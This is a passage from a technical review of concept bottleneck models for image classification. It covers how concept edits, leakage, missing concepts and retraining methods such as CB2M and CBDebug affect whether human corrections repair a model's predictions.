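If correct edits barely improve a model, it may not be using its concepts, or most of its concepts may already have been right. Deliberately wrong edits help to distinguish these explanations. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, compared the two kinds of edit on CUB, AwA2 and the celebrity faces of CelebA. Their standard CBM got about 91% of CUB's concepts right, so correcting every concept would change only about 9% of its yes-or-no answers, whereas entering the wrong value for every concept would change the other 91%. Accuracy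 should then fall sharply if the model depends on its concepts, and hardly change if it gets its information elsewhere.

Huang and colleagues compared a CEM with their own model, LDCBM, a CBM trained so that the image filters supporting a concept form a coherent group. On all three datasets, correct concept values improved the CEM's predictions less than LDCBM's, and wrong values harmed them less. This suggests that more of the CEM's information bypasses the part that an edit changes.

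The link between well-organised filters and stronger responses to edits is less clear. Huang and colleagues score this organisation from 0 to 1, and on CUB LDCBM scored 0.62, the plain CBM 0.50 and the CEM 0.36. They associate higher scores with stronger responses. But they also describe LDCBM's gain from correct values as approaching the plain CBM's, so the plain CBM responded at least as strongly despite its lower score. Each result comes from a single training run, and Huang and colleagues say that the responses do not directly measure leakage.

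The evidence that a model uses its concepts properly is stronger if its accuracy rises when someone enters true concept values, falls when they enter wrong ones and stays the same when they enter the model's own predictions. A large drop under wrong values isn't proof by itself, because a leaky model can lose accuracy whatever values someone enters.

The top-contributing condition of the three-way test sometimes makes a wrong edit by suppressing a concept that is in the picture. But it does this only on misclassified images, where removing true evidence for the wrong class looks like an improvement. Making the same edits on correctly classified images would be more informative. If suppressing concepts that are present rarely changed those predictions, the model would probably have another way to reach the answer.

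If a model's side path dominates, even the top-contributing edits would rarely change its predictions, so the existing conditions could reveal a problem. But they could not distinguish a dominant side path from redundant concepts as the cause. Suppressing several related concepts together would help distinguish them, because it removes redundant evidence but leaves a side path untouched.

### Activations that do not track their names

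Suppose the concept "striped breast" actually responds to forest backgrounds. The final layer then learns weights that reflect how useful forests are for recognising each species. When a person corrects the concept, the layer applies those weights to a value that describes stripes, so the prediction may still be wrong.

Huang and colleagues give an example of this using a photograph of a Green Violetear, a hummingbird. When they covered the parts of the bird that several concepts describe, the scores of some of those concepts rose instead of falling. The model's predictions for two of the four concepts shown became wrong, but it still named the right species.

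This kind of fault may explain why true corrections on CUB helped SL-CBM but harmed the two older models it was compared with, a post-hoc CBM (PCBM) and CSS, which is also concept-based. Zhang and colleagues measured what share of the concepts truly present in an image were among each model's highest-scoring ones. The share was 84% for SL-CBM, 69% for PCBM and 59% for CSS. Their class accuracies were much closer, at 61%, 59% and 51%. On another dataset, RIVAL-10, a version of PCBM classified 90% of the images correctly but identified only 40% of the concepts.

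Zhang and colleagues conclude that corrections can do harm when a model has not learned its concepts faithfully. The concept accuracies support this, but the form of the edit may also have contributed. A post-hoc CBM's activations are not probabilities, so replacing one with a true value of 0 or 1 may give the final layer a number on the wrong scale. Replacing the activations in PCBM and CSS with the models' own predictions, rounded to 0 or 1, would show how much of the harm comes from the change in scale.

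Skirzyński and colleagues adapted the values to the model's scale, but corrections still made label-free models less accurate. On Derm7pt, a set of skin images for which clinicians had labelled seven concepts, the accuracy of a CBM trained on these labels rose from 69.0% to 83.8% when it received the true values. A label-free model fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after up to two corrections per image and recovered only to 68.8% after all seven. In a single run on 25 of CUB's species, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of the CBM with human labels from 39.6% to 70.6% but lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%.

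The three-way test would not clearly expose this fault, because suppressing a concept lowers the wrong class's score by the concept's weight times the change in its activation, whatever that activation measures. The fault would show up only in the manual condition, either as a low rate of corrective flips or as no advantage over a control with shuffled concept labels. The results on label-free models also affect how to read the comparison with HypCBM, because an LF-CBM is easy to beat in a test of correctability if true corrections often harm it.

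### Answers the model cannot tell apart

The probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) represents each concept by a vector with some uncertainty around it. When a person corrects a concept, the program replaces the vector computed from the image with a learned vector that means "present" or "absent". Skirzyński and colleagues found that for some concepts these two vectors are nearly identical, so the prediction is almost the same whichever answer the person gives.

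A correct edit may fail because ProbCBM learns its vectors for "present" and "absent" by matching them to its own concept detector. If the detector can't detect whether a robot has knees, robots with and without knees produce similar vectors, and the vectors for "present" and "absent" end up close together. Corrections are therefore weakest for the concepts that the model detects worst, which most need correcting.

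In the sparse version of the robot task, the detectors were no better than chance on two of the three body parts that mattered. ProbCBM assigned every robot to the common type and was right 87.5% of the time. Correcting up to one concept per robot left its accuracy at 87.5%, and correcting up to three lowered it to 87.2%. Correcting every concept raised it to 91.6%.

Other models improved much more when corrected, despite having the same poor detectors. With up to one perfect correction per robot, the standard CBM gained 11 percentage points and a CEM gained 7. The CBM's second stage was trained on true concept values, and the CEM received random corrections during training, so both had learned what the true value of a knee concept implies for the class.

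HypCBM and the LF-CBM use a single number for each concept, so they can't have exactly this fault. But if an activation is mostly noise, a sparse final layer will tend to give it no weight, and correcting it will then do nothing. Skirzyński and colleagues produced this effect by forcing the weight for knees to zero in a CBM. The model became more accurate without corrections, but correcting every concept added only one or two percentage points instead of about eight.

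The three-way test would miss such a concept because the manual and top-contributing rules both select concepts with large contributions. Only the random rule might select it, and the resulting flat curve would look like a successful negative control.

### Concepts missing from the list

Correcting a model's concepts cannot supply information that none of those concepts represent. Shin and colleagues showed this with synthetic data in which they hid some of the concepts needed to determine the class. Correcting every available concept brought the error to zero when none were hidden, but left an error of about 13% when half were hidden.

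In one version of the robot task, Skirzyński and colleagues built the concept list from a training sample with only six of the ten foot shapes, so 40% of the test robots had feet that the list didn't cover. Every foot concept on the list was truly absent for these robots, so there was nothing to correct about their feet. Even with all concepts corrected, the CBM classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. With a complete list, the figures were 91% and 93%.

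A richer model does not automatically make up for the gap. The CEM's vectors contained the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but in a form that a model trained on the familiar feet could not use reliably. A simple classifier trained on the vectors of robots with unfamiliar feet could identify the shape with 99% accuracy, while one trained on the familiar robots managed only 30 to 90%, depending on the training run.

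Missing concepts also encourage leakage, because the model can carry the missing information only in the activations of the remaining concepts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports a leakage score of 4.7 for a soft joint model on CUB with the full concept list. Removing the half of the concepts that best predicted the class raised the score to 16.3, and removing a random half raised it to 13.0. An incomplete concept list can therefore limit the benefit of corrections and also make them harmful.

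Even with a complete list of concepts, a correct edit can fail to correct the prediction if the second stage hasn't learned how the concepts determine the class. In the Sudoku task, a board is valid only if all 27 concepts are true. With every concept set to its correct value, the CBM still gave boards with two broken rules an average 0.89 probability of being valid, because the fault is in the second stage, which concept edits don't change.

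A missing concept would leave indirect signs in the three-way test. The manual edit might lower the confidence in the wrong class without making the right class win, because no concept represents the evidence for the right class. Some misclassified images would drop out of the manual condition because every active concept would be truly present. Reporting how many images dropped out, and how many predictions flipped to another wrong class, would roughly indicate how often gaps in the concept list caused the mistakes.

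### Training models to respond to corrections

Independent training is the simplest remedy for leakage, and Shin and colleagues found that corrections generally worked best with it. Without corrections, however, it can reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues' bird models had an error of 24.0% with independent training and 19.9% with joint training. Independent training also requires true concept labels for the training images, which label-free models are designed to do without. The final layer of LF-CBM therefore has to learn from the model's own activations, as does HypCBM's on datasets without concept labels.

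Rounding each activation to 0 or 1 removes the fine differences that leak information. Shin and colleagues found that models with rounded activations start with a higher error than unrounded ones but catch up as people make corrections. But rounding alone may not remove much leakage. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, jointly trained models scored 4.3 for leakage with rounding and 4.7 without it, and rounding lowered accuracy on CUB from 70.8% to 65.0%.

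Another approach penalises extra information during training. Almudévar and colleagues add a term that, for yes-or-no concepts, is proportional to

$$\gamma \sum_j (z_j - t_j)^2,$$

where $z_j$ is the activation of concept $j$, and $t_j$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If every image with a concept gets nearly the same activation, there is little room left for anything else. The table shows the effect of increasing $\gamma$. Leakage here is the percentage of uncertainty that the activations remove about relevant properties missing from the concept list.

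| Penalty | Shapes3D leakage | Shapes3D accuracy | CUB leakage | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Low | 2.5 | 100.0 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 32.2 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
| High | 0.0 | 30.1 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

On Shapes3D, the concepts carry little information about the class, so nearly all the accuracy depended on leakage, and a small amount of leakage was enough for perfect accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues regard the drop in accuracy under the penalty as a sign that it works. On CUB, a low or medium penalty barely reduced accuracy. Low and medium penalties also gave the best results when the researchers corrected concepts, while the plain CBM's error could rise as they corrected more of them.

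*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* instead penalises the total information that the concepts contain about the image. This cut the soft joint model's leakage score on CUB from 4.7 to 2.0 and raised its accuracy slightly. On AwA2, the penalty raised average accuracy over the sequence of corrections from 84.8% to 91.5%. The penalised model's accuracy before any correction was 87.8%. The CUB results are less consistent: the paper says accuracy rises steadily with each correction, but it reports an average of 65.6% over the sequence, below the 72.7% it gives for the same kind of model without corrections. The two figures may come from different training runs.

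Unlike penalties on the activations, intervention-aware training can deal with a side path. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* adds a loss that penalises class mistakes that remain after every listed concept has been set to its true value. With this loss, the bird model with 500 unnamed variables responded about as strongly to corrections as the one with 20. Correcting all 22 concepts raised the smaller model's accuracy from 68% to above 90%. Some of this gain may arise because CUB's labels describe species rather than individual birds.

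When Koh and colleagues replaced the small network in the second stage of their x-ray models with a linear layer, corrections became less effective, although accuracy without corrections was similar. They could not explain why. The result is relevant to HypCBM and the LF-CBM, which both have linear final layers.

### When leakage is useful

Strictly enforcing the bottleneck makes sense if the concepts are sufficient for the task, but most concept lists are incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) therefore distinguishes harmful leakage from benign leakage, which adds useful information without preventing corrections from working. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* summarises and builds on this argument.

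Leaky models can be much more accurate than strict ones. When the researchers kept only nine of AwA2's 85 concepts, a linear classifier given their true values was 76.2% accurate, so even perfect corrections could not raise a strict linear model much above that. The stochastic CBM, which passes only yes-or-no values to its final layer, reached 68.4%. The two leaky models, the residual version and a CEM, reached 91.8% and 91.9%, close to an ordinary network's 92.5%. A user who wants accurate predictions would have good reason to prefer either leaky model, provided that it still responds to corrections.

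The control with the model's own answers can check this. On the robots that Skirzyński and colleagues edited in the balanced task, a CEM lost 16.4 percentage points when it received its own answers, so the edits did destroy useful information. But it gained 18.0 points with the true answers, which outweighed the loss. ProbCBM lost a similar 15.3 points with its own answers but gained only 3.2 with the true ones. For the label-free model with concepts written by a language model, the true answers were no better than the model's own.

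This defence doesn't make leaky activations easier to understand. A person who sees a score of 0.75 for "metal cabinets" can't tell that the final layer treats it as evidence for a server room. Not all the leakage in an accurate model contributes to its accuracy, either. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, a CEM with intervention-aware training had the highest leakage score on CUB, 8.7, and was 75.9% accurate. Adding the information penalty reduced the score to about 6.1 and raised accuracy to 77.8%.

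## From one corrected prediction to a repaired model

Suppressing "electrical equipment" for one picture of a locker room changes neither the network that falsely detected the equipment nor the weights that made it evidence for a server room. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* that similar errors may therefore return on new images. A lasting repair has to change something the model will use again, such as its concept detectors, its weights or the data it learns from.

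### Matching the repair to the error

The four kinds of error that Oikarinen and colleagues found in their ImageNet model call for different repairs.

| What is wrong | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The class label | The label is wrong or ambiguous | None, because the model may be right |
| The concept list | Two species of snake differ in patterns that are hard to put into words | Add a concept, then retrain the concept layer and the final layer |
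| An activation | The model detects "a hat" in a picture of a strainer | Overwrite the activation for that picture |
| A weight | The model calls a hamper a shopping basket, although its active concepts fit the picture | Change the weight |

Oikarinen and colleagues corrected wrong concept activations only one picture at a time, because the network that computes them is mostly a black box. They concentrated on the final layer, whose weights anyone can read and change.

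To edit a weight, they looked for a misclassified image with a clear label and plausible concepts. They then chose a concept that was highly active in the image and mattered for the true class but not the wrong one. For the hamper, they chose "made of rope or string", one of its five most active concepts, because hampers are more often woven than shopping baskets.

The edit adds $\Delta w$ to the concept's weight for the true class and subtracts the same amount from its weight for the wrong class. If the wrong class leads by $\Delta s$ and the concept has activation $a_i$, the edit closes the gap by $2a_i\,\Delta w$. To put the true class ahead by a margin $b$, the change has to be

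$$\Delta w = \frac{\Delta s + b}{2a_i}.$$

They usually set $b$ between 0.2 and 2. A highly active concept needs only a small change in weight, which limits the effect on other images.

Five such edits changed ten of the final layer's 4.5 million weights. They corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. The edits directly affected ten classes with 500 validation images in total, so accuracy on those classes rose by 4.2 percentage points. But the researchers chose edits that helped on these same images, so the gain on new images may be smaller.

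A weight edit can also hide a different fault. In the invented two-class example, the model misclassifies the locker room as a server room because it falsely detects electrical equipment. Someone who overlooked this could raise the weight of "row of doors" for "locker room" from 2 to 4 and lower its weight for "server room" from 0 to −2. This would correct the prediction by lowering the confidence in "server room" from 0.89 to 0.43. But the false detection would remain, and the model would be more likely to misclassify server rooms with a row of doors as locker rooms.

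### Pruning a known misleading concept

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested weight edits on ten MetaShift tasks where they knew the fault in advance, similar to the tasks in their study with 30 volunteers. In one, every training picture of a table also showed a dog, but no test picture did, so they set the weight of "dog" for "table" to zero.

Pruning a large positive weight also puts the class at a disadvantage, because its score can no longer rise as high as other classes' scores. A second version of the edit therefore scaled up the class's remaining positive weights until they added up to the total before pruning. If "dog" had a weight of 3 and two other concepts had weights of 1 each, pruning "dog" would reduce the total from 5 to 2, and rescaling would raise both remaining weights to 2.5.

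The table gives accuracy as a percentage, averaged over the ten tasks. Fine-tuning again uses pictures from the test setting.

| Model | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | 65.6 | 68.6 | 75.0 | 85.9 |
| Hybrid post-hoc CBM | 65.7 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 86.1 |

Pruning and rescaling gave the plain model almost half of the gain from fine-tuning, without any new pictures. Rescaling accounted for about two thirds of their combined gain. Scaling up the weights without pruning "dog" would have shown how much of the improvement depended on removing the misleading concept. In practice, someone has to find that concept first, as the volunteers did.

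The hybrid model achieved less than a third of the gain from fine-tuning. Its side path can still carry information about dogs after pruning removes the named concept's weight. This problem can affect even a model that handles single corrections well. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that its model responded to such corrections on every dataset despite having a side path, but this result doesn't show whether pruning a weight would remove the same information from the side path.

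### Reusing past corrections

A system can also make a correction last by storing it. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) introduced the concept bottleneck memory model (CB2M), which adds a memory to an ordinary CBM. When a person corrects the concepts predicted for a picture, CB2M stores the correction with the picture's encoding, the vector that enters the last layer of the concept network. For each new picture, it finds the stored mistake with the most similar encoding and applies its correction if the distance between the two encodings is below a threshold.

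A loose threshold reuses more corrections but also applies them where they don't belong. Steinmann and colleagues therefore looked for the loosest threshold that did not lower accuracy on the training images.

They simulated the corrections from dataset labels and tested the memory on three tasks. For CUB, they stored corrections for the test photographs, then applied them to copies altered by changes such as blur, noise or different colours. In the other two tasks, a model had to recognise a handwritten digit and decide whether it was odd or even. One training set lacked 95% of the nines, and in the other, colour was a misleading clue to the digit. The table gives the percentage of correct class predictions. "Matched" images are those for which the memory found a similar mistake.

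| Task | CBM | CB2M | Fine-tuned CBM | CBM, matched images | CB2M, matched images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered birds | 64.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 5.0 | 88.7 |
| Few nines | 91.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 | 22.5 | 93.7 |
| Misleading colours | 68.6 | 74.9 | 88.1 | 20.1 | 85.9 |

The memory fixed most of the mistakes it recognised, but the gaps between the columns imply that it matched only about 5% of the birds, 4% of the digits in the task with few nines and 10% of the coloured digits. Fine-tuning the model on the same corrected data did better on two of the three tasks. CB2M, though, needs no further training, and a user can inspect its memory and delete a bad correction.

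These corrections also contained more information than a typical human correction. In the digit tasks, the concept is the digit itself, so copying a correction gives the new picture the corrected digit from the most similar stored mistake. On CUB, a full set of concept values nearly identifies the species. A correction such as "no electrical equipment" would be riskier to copy, because the next locker room might have a fuse box.

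CB2M can also use its memory to flag predictions that are probably wrong, which would help people avoid damaging correct ones. On CUB, it ranked a randomly chosen mistake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct prediction 85% of the time, compared with 84% for flagging predictions with low confidence. When the training pictures had coloured patches that revealed the class, the figures were 85% and 77%. Both methods received a few pictures without patches for that test.

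CB2M leaves the faulty concept network in place. Lin and colleagues instead change the network itself, by correcting a wrong concept label in the training data or adding a corrected test image to it. To avoid retraining from scratch, they estimate the parameters that retraining would produce. For a set of corrected labels, the estimate for the concept network is

$$\theta' \approx \theta - H^{-1}\sum\left[\nabla \ell(\text{corrected label}) - \nabla \ell(\text{old label})\right].$$

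The bracket measures how each correction changes the direction in which training would push the parameters $\theta$. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, and its inverse converts that change into a step of the right size. The method then updates the final layer in a similar way, because its inputs have changed.

This approach suits activations that are repeatedly wrong for the same reason. But it approximates ordinary retraining, so if nearly every waterbird in the training pictures is on water, correcting a few labels will not stop the model from learning to treat water as a sign of a waterbird.

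### Why removing a concept may not be enough

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, ICLR 2026) deals with misleading patterns of this kind. One of its experiments uses Waterbirds, a synthetic dataset in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training pictures have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. A model that relies on the background can do well on average and still fail on waterbirds over land. Enouen and Galhotra therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and background that the model handles worst.

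Enouen and Galhotra give two reasons why an expert may fail to repair the model by removing concepts such as "forest" and "tree". The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, so the model still responds to the background. The model may also have relied so heavily on the removed concepts that it never learned to use the bird's own features.

*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) gives an example of a model that depended on irrelevant concepts. The researchers removed the contributions of clearly irrelevant concepts from two models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of everyday images. Removing 13 concepts from a linear CBM reduced its accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%, while removing five from their own model, HCBM, reduced its accuracy only from 96.2% to 95.1%. The linear model lost about four times as much accuracy per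 removed concept.

### How CBDebug retrains the model

Enouen and Galhotra call their retraining method CBDebug. It starts from the list of concepts that the expert has removed and proceeds as follows:

1. The original model scores every training image for the removed concepts. These scores serve as labels for the misleading feature, so nobody has to mark the background of each picture.
2. A program gives each image a weight that reflects how unusual its combination of class and background is. It trains a small classifier to tell the real pairs of concept scores and classes from pairs with shuffled classes. If the classifier gives an image a probability $\eta$ of coming from the shuffled set, the image's weight is $\eta/(1-\eta)$.
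3. The program alters some of the images with low weights, whose backgrounds fit the misleading pattern. For a text-based model, it may blend a waterbird on water with a picture of bamboo, using 75% of the original and 25% of the bamboo. The class label stays the same.
4. The model trains again on the weighted and altered images.

The weights for one user's choices on Waterbirds show how far the second step goes.

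| Training images | Number | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 7.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.6 |

Only 5% of the waterbirds are on land, but after weighting they account for about 39% of the total weight given to waterbirds. For landbirds, the share on land falls from 95% to about 88%. The background therefore still helps predict the class, but much less than before. Removing the link completely would require an average weight of about 15 for waterbirds on land.

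### What retraining achieved

The researchers tested CBDebug on a post-hoc CBM and on PIP-Net, whose concepts are recurring image patches instead of words. They used Waterbirds and a version of MetaShift in which the model must tell cats from dogs and the misleading clue is whether the animal is indoors. The table gives worst-group accuracy as a percentage, averaged over six sessions with different users.

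| Model and dataset | Original | Removal only | Removal, ordinary retraining | Reweighting only | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 74.2 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 55.6 | 51.9 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 87.3 | 89.3 |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly but made the post-hoc CBM much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect the results differ because the post-hoc CBM uses only 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net, so it has fewer to predict with after removal.

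After background concepts are removed, ordinary retraining can make the model rely on the background again through a different concept. The original post-hoc CBM's five strongest concepts for landbirds included "forest" and "tree". After removal and ordinary retraining, the top five included "bamboo". After CBDebug, all five described the bird (for example, "olive crown" and "hawk-like body").

CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy in all four cases, but the results for the post-hoc CBM varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points on Waterbirds. Reweighting alone scored slightly higher than the full method there, but with that much variation the difference means little. Users also disagreed about which of the post-hoc CBM's concepts were misleading, with average agreement of 51% on Waterbirds and 45% on MetaShift.

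The human feedback may account for only part of the gain. For PIP-Net, the researchers also tried Learning from Failure, which works without human feedback and uses the way a model learns to infer which images break the misleading pattern. It reached 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift, 4.0 and 1.3 points below CBDebug. Running CBDebug on randomly chosen concepts would test more directly whether it matters which concepts people remove.

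The language model GPT-3.5 could also replace the user when the concepts were words. With its choices, CBDebug raised the post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 58.3%. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise hair colour and the misleading clue was gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Whether that counts as a repair depends on how much the user cares about the worst group.

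Pruning a single weight can stop a model from using "dog" as misleading evidence for "table" while keeping it as good evidence for "kennel". CBDebug can't do this because it removes a concept for the whole task.

### Automatic repair of the original network

In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues use concepts to repair a network that has no concept layer. Their method, CBM-HNMU, first picks out classes that the network often confuses and trains a small linear CBM to imitate the network's predictions on those classes. It then looks for harmful concepts, which support wrong predictions or count against the true class, and sets the weights of the worst ones to zero. Finally, it trains the original network to imitate the edited CBM on the confused classes while keeping its old predictions on the others.

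CBM-HNMU chooses concepts much as the top-contributing rule does. Because the CBM is linear, a concept's support for a class in one image is its weight times the square of its activation. CBM-HNMU adds up these values over many validation images and uses the true classes to decide which concepts count as harmful. No one checks whether the concept is present in the image. In one example, the network confused sword lilies with bougainvilleas, and the method removed a concept describing the centre of the flower, which looks similar in both.

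Accuracy rose in every test, by 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points. The gain averaged about one point for each of the six network designs Xiong and colleagues tried.

Xiong and colleagues also removed randomly chosen concepts and passed the result back to the network in the same way. Across two networks and three datasets, accuracy rose by an average of 0.72 points with the selected concepts removed and 0.30 with random ones removed. They present this as evidence for their selection rule, which did better in all six comparisons. But about 40% of the gain did not depend on choosing the right concepts. The extra training on validation images may explain some of that 40%, and passing back the CBM without removing any concepts would test this.

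### What the three-way test predicts about repair

The result of the manual condition can be used to predict what a weight edit will do to the same picture. In the two-class locker-room example, "electrical equipment" has no weight for "locker room", so pruning its weight for "server room" has the same effect as suppressing its activation. Both lower the confidence in "server room" from 0.89 to 0.43. But pruning also removes electrical equipment as evidence in every picture of a real server room. The model would now classify a real server room with the same activations as a "locker room", and the three-way test would not show this error.

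Corrective flips in the manual condition suggest that false activations caused the mistakes, and false activations are hard to repair permanently in HypCBM. Uyterlinde and colleagues take HypCBM's concept scores from HyCoCLIP without further training, so only the final layer learns from the task. Lowering a concept's weight in that layer would reduce the effect of false detections, but also of true ones. CBDebug has the same limit in a post-hoc CBM, where it retrains only the final layer.

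The top-contributing condition could help to find faulty weights if someone also checked whether the suppressed concept was in the picture. If suppressing a concept that is there corrects the prediction, its weight may be faulty. A global repair would probably be worthwhile if one concept accounted for 200 of 1,000 corrective flips, but if hundreds of concepts accounted for a few flips each, correcting single predictions might be the only practical option.

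Uyterlinde and colleagues also added noise, blur and weather effects to CIFAR-100 images and measured the overlap between the sets of active concepts before and after. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was on average 0.3 higher for HypCBM than for the LF-CBM. This is encouraging for repair because a repair based on one picture is more likely to work on similar pictures if they activate the same concepts, although the researchers did not test this.

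HypCBM's spreading of edits to related concepts might also prevent one concept from replacing another, as "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree" in the bird model. If all three were descendants of "vegetation", a single edit could remove them together. But HypCBM sets wide limits on what counts as a descendant, so the edit might also remove "tree-clinging-like body", which describes the bird.

To test repair directly, researchers would have people correct some of a model's mistakes and turn those corrections into a weight edit or new training data. They would then measure accuracy on unseen images from every class, including kinds of image the model already classified correctly.
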